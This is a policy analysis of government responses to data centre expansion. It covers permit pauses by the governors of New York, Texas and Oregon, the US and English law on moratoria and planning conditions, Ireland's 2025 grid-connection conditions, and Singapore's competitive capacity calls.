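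Hochul gave her agencies other work during the pause. The state's economic development agency had 60 days to write guidance for towns that negotiate with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and similar benefits. The Department of Public Service also had 60 days to convene a working group on grid connections. The department must also consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, into which data centres might pay upfront. The environment department must assess whether it needs new rules on water. If the agencies finish these tasks, officials will have conditions ready to attach to permits when permitting resumes.

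The legislature had already passed a stricter bill. The Responsible Data Center Development Act cleared the Senate by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39 on 4 June (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It would halt state permits for a year for new sites with a peak demand of 20 MW or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). It would also set separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and require a public hearing on each project. Some renewable energy and labour requirements would start at 5 MW.

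Hochul's order is harsher than the bill in one respect, though. The bill exempts any project that has started construction by the day it takes effect, while the order exempts only those whose applications were complete. If a developer had poured foundations under a local permit but was still preparing its application for a state air permit, the bill would let it continue building, but the order would make it wait.

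Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by late July. According to Foley & Lardner, one of her staff called it complicated and described the order as the fastest way to act while negotiations continued. New York governors often leave contested bills until the last weeks of the year. A developer that cuts its project to 40 MW to escape the order could still be covered by the bill, which has a lower threshold, if she signs it.

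Maine's legislature considered a statewide pause in April 2026, but the bill did not become law. In June, Best Law Firms expected New York to be the first state to enact one. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Hochul's July order as the first state pause of its kind.

### Texas

Texas paused grid connections before it paused environmental permits. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit every data centre advancing through the connection process and to let no project move forward until they had finished. ERCOT was considering about 474 GW of requests, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and data centres made up about 90% of the new requests, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Each project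 had to report its tax breaks, electricity and water use, cooling system, owners, any power plant of its own, and plans for dealing with noise, light and traffic.

Developers could not tell how broad the order was. Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit* (2026) notes that the audit might cover ERCOT's whole queue or only "Batch Zero", the first group of projects that ERCOT planned to study together. It was also unclear whether a project could proceed once it had passed its own audit or had to wait until every audit was finished. Answering quickly would shorten a developer's wait only in the first case. Troutman Pepper Locke advised companies with money at stake to check their contracts for clauses on changes in the law, events outside the parties' control, and termination.

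The order also had no end date. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against Abbott for governor, complained that his pause "could be for one day", according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott halts Texas data center approvals* (2026). Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the directive vague and no substitute for legislation, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. Still, the audit gave Abbott leverage over developers. He announced in August that Vantage and others would comply with his new standards. In written testimony to state legislators, the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) replied that Vantage already had air permits for some of the backup generators at the two data centres it was building in San Antonio.

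On 21 September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects" until ERCOT completed its review. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes this as the latest in a series of escalating efforts to slow data centres before the November election. The extension closed a gap in the August order, because a developer that builds its own gas plant may not have to wait for a grid connection but does need an air permit.

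TCEQ kept issuing permits after the order. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) says that on 19 October Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that studies industrial pollution, identified 35 permitting actions that Texas regulators had taken since the order. Some were stormwater permits, which a builder needs before it can clear and level a large site. *Portal Texas Used to ‘Rubber Stamp’ Data Centers Down* (Gault, 2026) explains that this permit is a key approval for any construction project in Texas, and sometimes the final one.

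The likely cause was STEERS, the online system where builders file a notice, which can approve some permits automatically. Sam Law, a researcher at FracTracker, told Gault that the agency seemed to have forgotten about the system. He said it had approved work for OpenAI and Amazon that same week. TCEQ denied breaching the pause, according to KWBU's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026).

On 19 October the agency's interim director assured Abbott by letter that it had paused permits for construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers" (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). The next day, the agency said it had suspended the stormwater permits on Public Citizen's list. Gault saw 17 permits for data centre projects that the agency had changed from active to suspended. On 21 October the agency shut down STEERS and required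 paper applications, so that staff could check each one for a link to a data centre. Companies use STEERS for many kinds of air and water permits and for routine reports (Foxhall, 2026, *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*), so the shutdown probably inconvenienced many businesses unconnected to data centres. Air emissions certifications and pollution notices for structures that support data centres still appeared to continue unchanged (Larned, 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*).

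Much of this was avoidable. Abbott's phrase, "related to data center projects", is broader than the agency's, "directly supporting data centers", so a gas plant that sells half its power to a data centre might fall under his but not the agency's. TCEQ also had no ready way to tell which applications belonged to data centres, but it could have compared lists with ERCOT, which was collecting details from 465 projects at the time. For automatic approvals, TCEQ could have added a question to the form asking whether the project served a data centre, and sent every "yes" to staff. Other applicants could then have kept using the system.

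Suspending a permit is also more disruptive than never issuing it, because the builder may already have crews and machines on site. Law worried that contractors, used to automatic approval, might not know about the suspensions and would keep building.

The pause ended in an equally muddled way. Abbott lost the election to Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centres affect communities, and TCEQ resumed normal permit reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). ERCOT had received answers from 93% of the 465 projects but did not plan to report its full findings until 10 December, for the utility commission to discuss a week later. If Abbott wanted the review to inform permit decisions, TCEQ restarted almost four weeks too early. The environmental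 pause had lasted less than eight weeks, and regulators had not fully applied it for much of that time.

### Oregon

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek began with state-owned land. On 30 July she cancelled the sale of 32 acres in Salem, where California developers' plan for a $5 billion data centre had angered residents. Dake (2026) reported in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* that it was unclear whether this would stop the project. On 8 September she froze all unapproved requests to buy, lease, cross or otherwise use state land for data centres. The freeze lasts until 1 July 2027 unless she or the legislature takes statewide action first.

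Kotek chose state land because she could act on it alone. KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026) quotes her telling a rally that day, "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law." Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026) reports that she did not know how many projects the freeze would affect, and that her chief of staff gave agencies until 14 September to report any pending requests. By mid-October her office said no agency was considering a data centre on state land, so the freeze was apparently not delaying any projects.

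The order of 9 October went much further. Kotek told the state's Department of Environmental Quality to pause air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. She also told it to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centres, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). This covers sites that would send their water to a city's treatment plant instead of getting their own permit. Developers cannot build most very large data centres in Oregon without these permits, even on private land. Amazon's planned site at Boardman, for example, was waiting for an air permit.

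Kotek did not announce this order publicly. Oregon Rural Action, a local campaign group, circulated her letter on 13 October, the day of the last debate in the governor's race, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). Amazon complained that she had acted abruptly and without consulting the workers, businesses and towns affected. It predicted that Oregon would lose thousands of construction jobs and billions of dollars of planned investment, but that would happen only if the projects left. If they waited until July, the jobs and spending would be delayed.

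Oregon's pause has the clearest end date of the three, and it leaves the legislature several months to pass a law after convening in January. But Kotek's advisory committee held seven fact-finding meetings over nine months and then, in September, published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" instead of the cost–benefit analysis it was supposed to write. Its final recommendations are due by the end of 2026. If they are equally tentative, legislators will have little evidence to work from.

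Oregon also had a more direct way to protect household electricity bills. A 2025 law has already led Portland General Electric to raise rates for data centres by 29% and lower them for other customers, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. The case for the pause therefore rests mainly on its effects on water, pollution and land.

### What the law demands of a temporary halt

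A governor can tell agencies how to use the discretion that statutes give them, but cannot change the statutes. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an order by Governor Hugh Carey because it imposed rules on state employees that the legislature had never enacted. Hochul's order has a stronger legal basis because it covers only discretionary permits and exempts complete applications.

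Kotek's legal position is more awkward. In August, the Oregon Governor's Office acknowledged in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* that the state lacked authority for a statewide moratorium, and it repeated this in September. In October she ordered a pause that would stop most data centre development. She could presumably argue that she is only delaying permits from an agency she supervises. But the federal Clean Air Act gives a state one year to decide a complete application from a major new source of air pollution. Oregon's pause is shorter than that, but an extension could break the deadline.

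Texas statutes give permit decisions to commissions whose members the governor appoints, so an order from the governor depends heavily on the commissioners' willingness to follow it. Troutman Pepper Locke expects the utility commission to ask the legislature in January 2027 for broader authority over data centres.

A halt also needs a legitimate public purpose and some rational connection to that purpose. Courts seldom find that a halt lacks either, and each of the three governors could point to a study or a legislative process. The stated purpose still matters later, because a court can use it to judge whether the pause is too long. For example, a pause to complete a study is hard to defend if nobody is working on the study.

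The main federal case on the length of building moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Planners had halted most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, under two successive moratoria, while they wrote a plan to protect the lake. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the landowners wanted a simple rule that the government owed them money for any period when they could not use their land.

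The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to require governments to pay owners for every pause. It told courts to weigh each case by how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably invested, and what kind of action the government took. The majority worried partly that a duty to pay every time would push planners into hasty decisions. It added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve special scepticism.

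Data centre pauses look fairly safe by this test. A landowner who has to wait a year to build a data centre can usually still farm the land or sell it. Courts compare the value of the property with and without the rule, so a developer could lose billions of dollars in delayed profit and still have a weak claim. New York runs the greatest risk of the three states, because its order has no deadline and Hochul herself estimates it will last about a year. Texas could run a similar risk if its next governor begins another pause, since the Supreme Court counted both Tahoe moratoria together.

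Vested rights are a bigger problem for Texas because the builders whose permits TCEQ suspended may already have spent money relying on them. Officials generally must give a permit holder notice and a chance to object before taking the permit away.

Coverage of the three state pauses mentions objections but no lawsuits, though developers have sued over county pauses in Chatham County, North Carolina, and Hill County, Texas. The Texas environmental pause ended too soon for a case to have got far, and large developers may not want to sue a regulator whose approval they will need again.

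### How much capacity is at risk in 2028

Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the United States to add 62.2 GW of data centre capacity in 2028. Most of that has not started construction, so state pauses could still affect it. A new pause would affect 2027 much less, because builders have already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states.

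The estimate dates from just before the elections of 3 November. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidates won, the figure would still be 5.7 GW, mainly because both candidates in Ohio and Oregon favoured a pause. Barkin and colleagues worry less about candidates who only want conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and then proceed.

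Hinojosa's victory moves the estimate towards the higher figure. Texas has nearly 30% of the national total for 2028, or about 18 GW. Adding the 5.7 GW gives about 24 GW, not counting any other state where the candidate who wanted a pause won.

Much less than 24 GW is likely to be late. That figure includes everything planned in those states, even projects that will have permits before a pause begins. The same analysts estimated in September that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW inside local restrictions faced delay, although a state pause is harder to avoid. Some projects would miss 2028 even without a pause, for lack of power or equipment. SemiAnalysis tells its paying subscribers which companies are most at risk, so it has a commercial interest in the risk looking large.

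The outcome depends mostly on how long Texas stops issuing permits. Hinojosa has promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, so the pause could continue indefinitely if they fail to agree. She takes office in January 2027, and the regular legislative session runs from 12 January to 31 May. A pause from her inauguration to the end of the session would last a little over four months. If permits resumed only when new laws took effect in late summer, the pause would last more than seven months.

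If those pauses delayed the opening of the early-stage 1 GW project discussed earlier by their full length, they would cost it roughly $1.2 billion and $2 billion respectively. Either could also cause the project to move to another state.

Developers have also had plenty of warning. From mid-November until the inauguration, they can seek permits from a regulator that is still issuing them, knowing that the next governor intends to stop it. Hinojosa's promise may therefore speed up some of the approvals she wants to prevent.

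## Granting permission on conditions: Ireland's rules for grid connections

A pause delays every project it covers, including those that would do little harm. A condition lets a project go ahead once the developer has dealt with a particular problem, but officials have to decide beforehand what would solve it and how they will check. Ireland has tried both with grid connections. In 2021 its energy regulator set criteria so demanding that very few new data centres could connect. In December 2025 the regulator replaced those criteria with more definite requirements.

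### How a condition works

A condition has to specify what the developer must do, by when, who checks, and what happens if the developer fails. Suppose a county wants a data centre to bring its own power supply. A condition that the developer "support local generation" doesn't specify any of this. A better one would bar the site from drawing grid power until the developer has built a new 100 MW plant and the grid operator has tested it and found that it works.

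The deadline affects how much officials can check and how much the developer stands to lose. The costs in this table come from the earlier estimates for a 1 GW campus.

| When the condition falls due | What officials can check | What failure costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Permits, contracts, deposits and designs | About $270 million for each month of delay |
| Before power is switched on | Equipment that exists and works | About $375 million a month without chips, $1.1 billion with them |
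| During operation | Meter readings, noise, water use and emissions | Lost income on any capacity that officials switch off |

Conditions that developers must meet before construction deter speculative applicants, as upfront payments do, but meeting them shows only what a developer intends to do. An Coimisiún Pleanála required one developer to sign a contract for renewable power before operating. That condition has a similar weakness, because the wind farm meant to supply the power might never be built.

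A condition that must be met before power is switched on is the easiest to enforce, because officials only have to withhold power until the developer proves it has complied. But one late turbine can leave a finished building idle. Officials can reduce this risk by letting a site open in stages as its equipment arrives.

Some requirements apply only once a site is running, such as limits on noise or the energy efficiency that Singapore demands. Officials may hesitate to shut down a working business with customers for breaking them, so a charge that rises with the size of the breach is a more believable threat than closure.

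### A moratorium that nobody declared

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. The law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* reports that about 97% of them are in Dublin. The grid operator, EirGrid, wrote its first connection policy for data centres in 2019. A revised version let developers strengthen an application by volunteering to generate power on site, but it had no system for checking compliance after connection, according to the law firm Philip Lee.

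By late 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the energy regulator, saw an "imminent threat to security of supply". On 23 November it told EirGrid and the local network company, ESB Networks, to judge each data centre mainly on whether its part of the network was short of spare capacity, whether it could generate or store at least as much power as it needed, and whether it could cut its use on request. They could offer a connection only if it suited the needs of the whole electricity system.

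The CRU considered and rejected a moratorium but reserved the right to impose one later, according to The Journal's *Energy regulator decides against moratorium on new data centres connecting to grid*. The Department of Enterprise had called a moratorium "disproportionate and inequitable". Friends of the Earth Ireland complained that the CRU had dismissed the idea with only a short explanation.

The criteria still had an effect close to a moratorium. The law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* calls it a "de facto" moratorium, and DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) reports that the network companies made few new offers. Dublin developers were in the worst position, because EirGrid could refuse a site in a constrained area even if the developer promised to generate all its own power. The restrictions lasted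 four years and, unlike the pause in Oregon, had no set end date.

Data centres' electricity use still rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025, to 7,663 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 23% of the national total, probably mainly because sites with existing contracts kept adding computers and drawing more of the power they had already reserved. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025, though the CSO figures can't show how much the criteria contributed.

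Much of the future growth will also come from existing contracts. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast that data centres will use 31% of the country's electricity by 2034, counting only demand already under contract. That may be too high, because the same forecast put their 2025 use at 9,400 GWh, well above metered use. Even so, pausing new connections limits demand slowly when a country has already promised so much capacity.

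### The conditions that replaced it

The CRU's decision of 12 December 2025 covers only data centres, although its title refers to "large energy users". Its requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid. The CRU states this in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data centre 1 MVA is close to 1 MW.

| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
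|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | Enough to cover the full import capacity, normally behind the site's own meter | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Enough to cover the full import capacity, on site or nearby, with its own meter and grid connection | 80% of annual demand |

Developers can't escape a threshold by dividing a campus into several small applications, because the network companies add up the whole project.

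The generation must be dispatchable, meaning the grid operator can call on it when needed. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026), which puts the decision into practice, also requires the capacity to be newly developed and to have no limit on its running hours, apart from maintenance and testing. This would exclude diesel backup generators whose permits allow them to run only in emergencies. The new plant must also sell into the wholesale market, so it adds to the supply available to everyone.

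The CRU requires "nearby" generation to be electrically close to the data centre, ideally connecting at the same point on the network, but did not set a maximum distance. Several data centres may share one plant. DLA Piper notes that these rules leave the network companies a lot of discretion. A developer that wants certainty therefore has a reason to build at the same connection point, even if land there costs more.

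In return, sites that comply are exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, in which the network companies order large users to reduce their consumption in an emergency. These sites could still lose power in a severe crisis, when the network companies may cut off any customer.

The CRU did less to help developers pay for the generation. Ireland has a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when supply is short. New plants normally get ten-year contracts, but a data centre's plant can bid only for one year at a time, according to Matheson. Lenders will probably lend less against such short contracts, so the developer may have to finance more of the plant itself.

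The renewable electricity must come from new or fully rebuilt projects in the Republic of Ireland. Projects that have received support through state schemes generally don't count. The developer can build wind or solar farms or contract with someone else who does. It must reach 80% within six years of the data centre first drawing power.

### What a 100 MW site would need

Suppose a 100 MW data centre uses on average 80% of its maximum power. This percentage is its load factor. Its yearly consumption is

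100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 700,800 MWh

and the renewable requirement is 80% of that, or 560,640 MWh.

An onshore wind farm in Ireland might produce 28% of its theoretical maximum over a year, or about 2,453 MWh for each megawatt installed. At that rate, the data centre would need about 229 MW of wind. At 11%, a plausible figure for Irish solar, it would need about 582 MW of panels. EirGrid counts the electricity the projects actually produce, so if network limits cut the wind farms' output by a tenth, the developer would need 254 MW of wind.

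The dispatchable capacity a developer must provide depends on the site's maximum power, however much it uses on average. EirGrid counts only the share of a plant's capacity that it can rely on when supply is short, using factors from the capacity market. If it counted 85% of a gas plant's capacity, the developer of a 100 MW site would need a plant of about 118 MW. Batteries that run out after a few hours would count for much less, and at 30% the developer would need about 333 MW of them, so the rule tends to favour gas.

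The developer can also count renewables towards the dispatchable requirement, at a similarly reduced value. If EirGrid counted 10% of the 229 MW of wind, the gas plant could shrink from 118 MW to 91 MW. But the data centre can't open until its dispatchable supply is working, while the wind farms may follow up to six years later. The developer could presumably open with the smaller gas plant only if it built the wind farms early.

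A data centre could match 80% of its annual demand with renewable power and still run on it less than 80% of the time. The wind farms could produce a surplus during a stormy month and almost nothing in a calm week, when gas plants would supply much of the data centre's power.

The six-year period also adds emissions. If the renewable share rose steadily from zero to 80%, other sources would supply about 2.5 million MWh over the six years. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, a rough figure for gas, that is about a million tonnes from one site.

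### Where there is room to connect

A developer that meets all these requirements may still not get a connection. Greater Dublin is fully constrained for large data centres, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026). EirGrid estimates that its 220-kilovolt network may have room for 50–100 MW in each of Galway, Limerick and Cork, or 150–300 MW in total. The 100 MW site could take all the available capacity in one of those areas. Many of the substations also need refurbishment, which makes new connections there unlikely before the mid-2030s.

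There may be more room where new renewable generation connects at the same point as the data centre. But Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) reports that early results of a survey by the network companies suggest developers could want another 5.8 GW in the medium term. The upper end of EirGrid's estimate, 300 MW, is about 5% of that.

Only the location test steers projects within Ireland. The generation and renewables requirements apply across the country, so they raise the cost of building in Ireland relative to other countries without making Galway more attractive than Dublin. For the location test to work well, developers need to know where there is capacity before they buy land. The CRU told the network companies to judge each location separately, instead of treating whole regions alike, and to publish capacity information regularly. EirGrid doesn't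 expect to publish its full maps until 2027.

The CRU wants the government to take over more of this work, with a national plan for where data centres go and what infrastructure they need. In January 2026 the government proposed putting very large electricity users near renewable generation, including in "green energy parks", especially from 2030. Arthur Cox also thinks the main requirements would fit better in spatial planning than in the rules for grid connections.

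### Applying and enforcing the rules

The Irish rules use all three kinds of deadline. A developer must have a valid planning application for the data centre before EirGrid will hold the mandatory meeting that precedes a grid application. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Storm in a DCCOPP*, the gas plant or battery must have full planning permission, and the period for legal challenge must have ended, before the developer accepts a connection offer. The plant must be operating before the data centre draws power, and the renewables must reach 80% within six years.

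These steps make the data centre depend on other people's projects. The developer's application must name the generators that will meet each requirement, and each generator goes through a separate connection process. The wind or solar farms also need full planning permission before the developer can accept its own connection offer, which lapses after two months. A developer whose wind farm still faces an objection at that point could have to apply again.

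If a data centre's dispatchable plant fails after the site opens, the data centre must have a credible plan to replace it immediately. Otherwise EirGrid can reduce the site's import capacity or disconnect it. If the renewables fall short of 80% after six years, EirGrid can reduce the site to the capacity they support. For example, if the 100 MW site's wind farms produced only 280,320 MWh a year, half the required amount, they would cover 80% of an annual demand of 350,400 MWh. At the same load factor, EirGrid could therefore cut the site to 50 MW.

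By the earlier estimates, leaving 50 MW of installed chips idle would cost about $670 million a year. The threat of a cut gives a developer a strong reason to comply, but EirGrid may not want to carry it out if the site serves banks or hospitals, or if a planning authority caused the shortfall by refusing a wind farm. Matheson notes that the decision doesn't specify whether a cut would be temporary. A moderate charge for missing a target in, say, the third year would be easier to impose and would reveal problems sooner.

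### What happened in 2026

The CRU wanted the new application process ready by 31 March 2026, but EirGrid's version is dated 20 May. EirGrid expects to take about seven and a half months to make an offer if the generators already have connection offers, and up to 18 months if everyone applies together. A developer that applied on 20 May would get an offer in January 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps not until November. It is too soon to judge the new rules by the number of connections.

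Applications from before 12 December 2025 remain under the 2021 criteria. In October, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal against one older project, the €1.6 billion data centre at Ennis, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026).

Developers have turned to gas on a large scale. The CRU calculated that 17 planned data centres would use as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026). It warned that the country would struggle to find enough gas in extremely cold weather. Data centres could get cheaper gas if they accepted that their supply might be interrupted.

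Interruptible gas could undermine the generation requirement. Demand for both electricity and gas tends to rise in cold weather, so a data centre's plant might lose its fuel when the grid needed its power. A plant with a second fuel stored on site could keep running, though probably with higher emissions. Some developers might prefer to avoid the grid and run on their own gas plants, but the government's policy is against such "islanded" sites.

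Industry groups first welcomed the December decision for ending the uncertainty, but by October 2026 they were complaining about the wait for connections. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) describes delays that "deter data centre developers from investing here". The complaint comes from a lobbyist, but it is consistent with the network figures. Written conditions don't help much if Dublin is full and other cities have room for only a few large sites.

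Climate groups think the rules are too weak. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth sued the CRU, arguing that the policy breaches Irish and European law and would keep the country dependent on gas for years. The High Court let their case proceed on 27 April 2026, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). Matt O'Neill, a climate researcher quoted by The Irish Times (2026), called the 80% target a "step change" but said the six-year period could mean significant use of fossil fuels at first.

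Section 15 of Ireland's climate act requires public bodies to act consistently with national climate goals as far as practicable. TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres it's about data centres* reports that the CRU had argued the act gave it no power to set connection policy beyond its existing functions. The Supreme Court later ruled on a proposed wind farm in County Laois. The planning lawyer Fred Logue said the ruling meant that authorities must refuse anything "manifestly inconsistent" with the country's limits on emissions.

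That standard may be hard for the climate groups to meet. The CRU can point to its 80% requirement, although the groups can respond that it does not fully apply for six years. When the High Court began hearing the case in November, the CRU's lawyers said its primary role was to protect the security of electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). If the climate groups win, the CRU may have to demand renewables sooner or restrict the use of gas. EirGrid has warned developers that they apply at their own risk while the case continues.

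### What the law lets officials demand

The climate groups argue that the CRU should have demanded more, but developers more often complain that officials ask for too much. In Ireland, European law limits the grounds on which a network company may refuse a connection, and the company must give the applicant objective reasons. American and English law set more detailed tests for conditions attached to permission to build.

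American officials face the strictest tests when they demand land or money. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission would agree only if they let the public walk across their part of the beach. It said the larger house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court found that a path along the beach would not restore the view, so the condition lacked an "essential nexus", or connection, to the harm.

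*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a test of proportionality: a government must assess each project individually and show that its demand is roughly proportional to the project's effects. A shop owner wanted a bigger store and a paved car park, and the city demanded some of her land for a cycle path to offset the extra traffic. The Supreme Court accepted that a cycle path could reduce traffic, but found that the city had not shown that this one was likely to offset the traffic from the store. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money, and to cases where officials refuse a permit because the owner won't agree to their terms.

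Until recently, some states did not apply the constitutional tests to fees that a legislature had set for everyone. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such fees must also meet those tests. George Sheetz had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee, set by a general schedule, to put a prefabricated house on his land. The Court did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of projects must fit each project as closely as a fee set for one.

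Suppose a county demands $50 million from a data centre towards a $60 million water system, and the site would use five-sixths of the system's capacity. The county can show that the demand is connected to the site's effects and proportionate to them. A demand for the same sum to build a school would probably fail, because a site with 100 workers brings few children to the area. A condition on how an AI company protects its models would also be hard to link to a building's local effects.

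Limits on noise or water use take no land or money from the developer, so they usually have to meet only the looser test of a rational connection to a public purpose. Utility law normally governs the terms of a grid connection, and it generally requires reasonable charges and forbids undue discrimination between customers. An American state that wanted to copy Ireland's generation requirement would therefore probably do better to put it in the utility's connection terms than in a zoning permit. Even in a zoning permit, a requirement that matched the site's own demand could well be judged proportional.

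National policy in England requires planning conditions to be necessary, relevant to planning and to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable in all other respects. A condition to "use renewable power where possible" would fail because it is imprecise. A condition that another company's wind farm keep operating would be hard to enforce, because the data centre's owner may have no control over it. But a council can forbid the data centre from opening until the wind farm is working. Lawyers call this a Grampian condition, after a 1984 case about a road closure. Under government guidance, councils should not use one if there is no prospect of the work being done before the permission expires.

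English developers have some extra protection against conditions they must meet before construction starts. A council generally needs the applicant's written agreement to impose one, though it can refuse permission if the applicant won't agree.

Councils can't use a condition to demand money, so they have to negotiate a separate legal agreement. The payment can count in favour of the project only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable, directly related to it, and fair in scale. In *R (Wright) v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), a developer offered 4% of a wind turbine's turnover to a local community fund, and the council counted the offer in the project's favour. The UK Supreme Court held that this made the permission unlawful, because the donation had nothing to do with the use of the land. A data centre developer that offers a similar fund could also lose its permission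 if councillors treat the money as a reason to approve the site.

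## Rationing capacity among applicants: Singapore and Johor

Ireland's network companies test each data centre against written conditions. In Singapore, officials first decide how many megawatts of new data centres the country can take, and developers then compete for that capacity. Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, where officials judge each application on its own.

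### How a government allocates capacity

Capacity allocation works roughly like this:

1. Officials fix a total in megawatts, based on what the grid, the land supply or a climate target can bear.
2. They publish minimum requirements and the criteria they will use to rank bids.
3. Developers submit bids by a common deadline.
4. Officials score the bids against one another.
5. They award capacity to the best bids until the total runs out.
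6. They check that winners build on time and keep their promises, and take capacity back from those that don't.

Grid operators more often serve applicants in the order they apply. If ten developers each want 50 MW and only 200 MW is available, the first four to file get it. This is simple and leaves little room for favouritism, but it encourages speculators to file before they have a customer, as many did in Texas. An auction would give the capacity to the four highest bidders. The public would get the revenue, and officials would only have to compare one number per bidder. But bids depend on expected profit, which may have little to do with a data centre's emissions or its value to the rest of the economy.

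In a contest like Singapore's, developers bid with promises, such as cleaner power or local research. Officials can ask for whatever they value most. But promises are harder to compare than money, and a winner can break them after the losers have gone elsewhere.

### Singapore's halt and its two calls

Singapore's data centres grew from about 200 MW in 2015 to more than 1,000 MW in 2020 and came to use about 7% of the country's electricity, according to Lim's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. Singapore imports most of its fuel and has very little spare land. In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres.

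Officials invited bids for a pilot in July 2022, which most accounts treat as the end of the halt, but no developer won any capacity until July 2023. The pilot attracted more than 20 bids, and officials awarded 80 MW to four winners: Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Officials hoped to allocate more within 12 to 18 months, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*, but they took more than two years to issue the second call.

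It opened on 1 December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer. The Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment to Singapore, ran it with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital sector. EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) gives the main requirements:

- At least half the power must come from approved green sources. These include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, fuel cells with carbon capture, and solar panels built into or mounted on the building's walls.
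- Power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, must be 1.25 or better at full load.
- The building must earn a Platinum certificate under Singapore's Green Mark scheme for data centres, and the computers must meet a national efficiency standard.
- The developer must show how the project would strengthen Singapore as a hub for AI and improve its international connections.
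- The developer must state its planned investment and spending, and propose wider benefits such as research or training.

The efficiency requirement is only slightly tighter than before. The pilot capped the ratio at 1.3, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* (2026). A site with 40 MW of computers could draw up to 52 MW under the old limit and can draw up to 50 MW under the new one, about 4% less.

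The green power requirement is much harder to meet. All the winners must build on Jurong Island, an energy and chemicals hub where the government has set aside 20 hectares for up to 700 MW of data centres, as Caillavet (2025) reports in *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*. Solar panels covering all 20 hectares would produce only about 40 MW in full sun, so the operators will have to get most of their green power from fuels that are still scarce. Paul Mah, a technology commentator, told Lim that Singapore wants renewables but does not have them yet.

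EDB and IMDA announced the results on 21 August 2026. They had received more than 20 proposals and provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026). All four promised to get more than half their power from green sources. The agencies will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another call.

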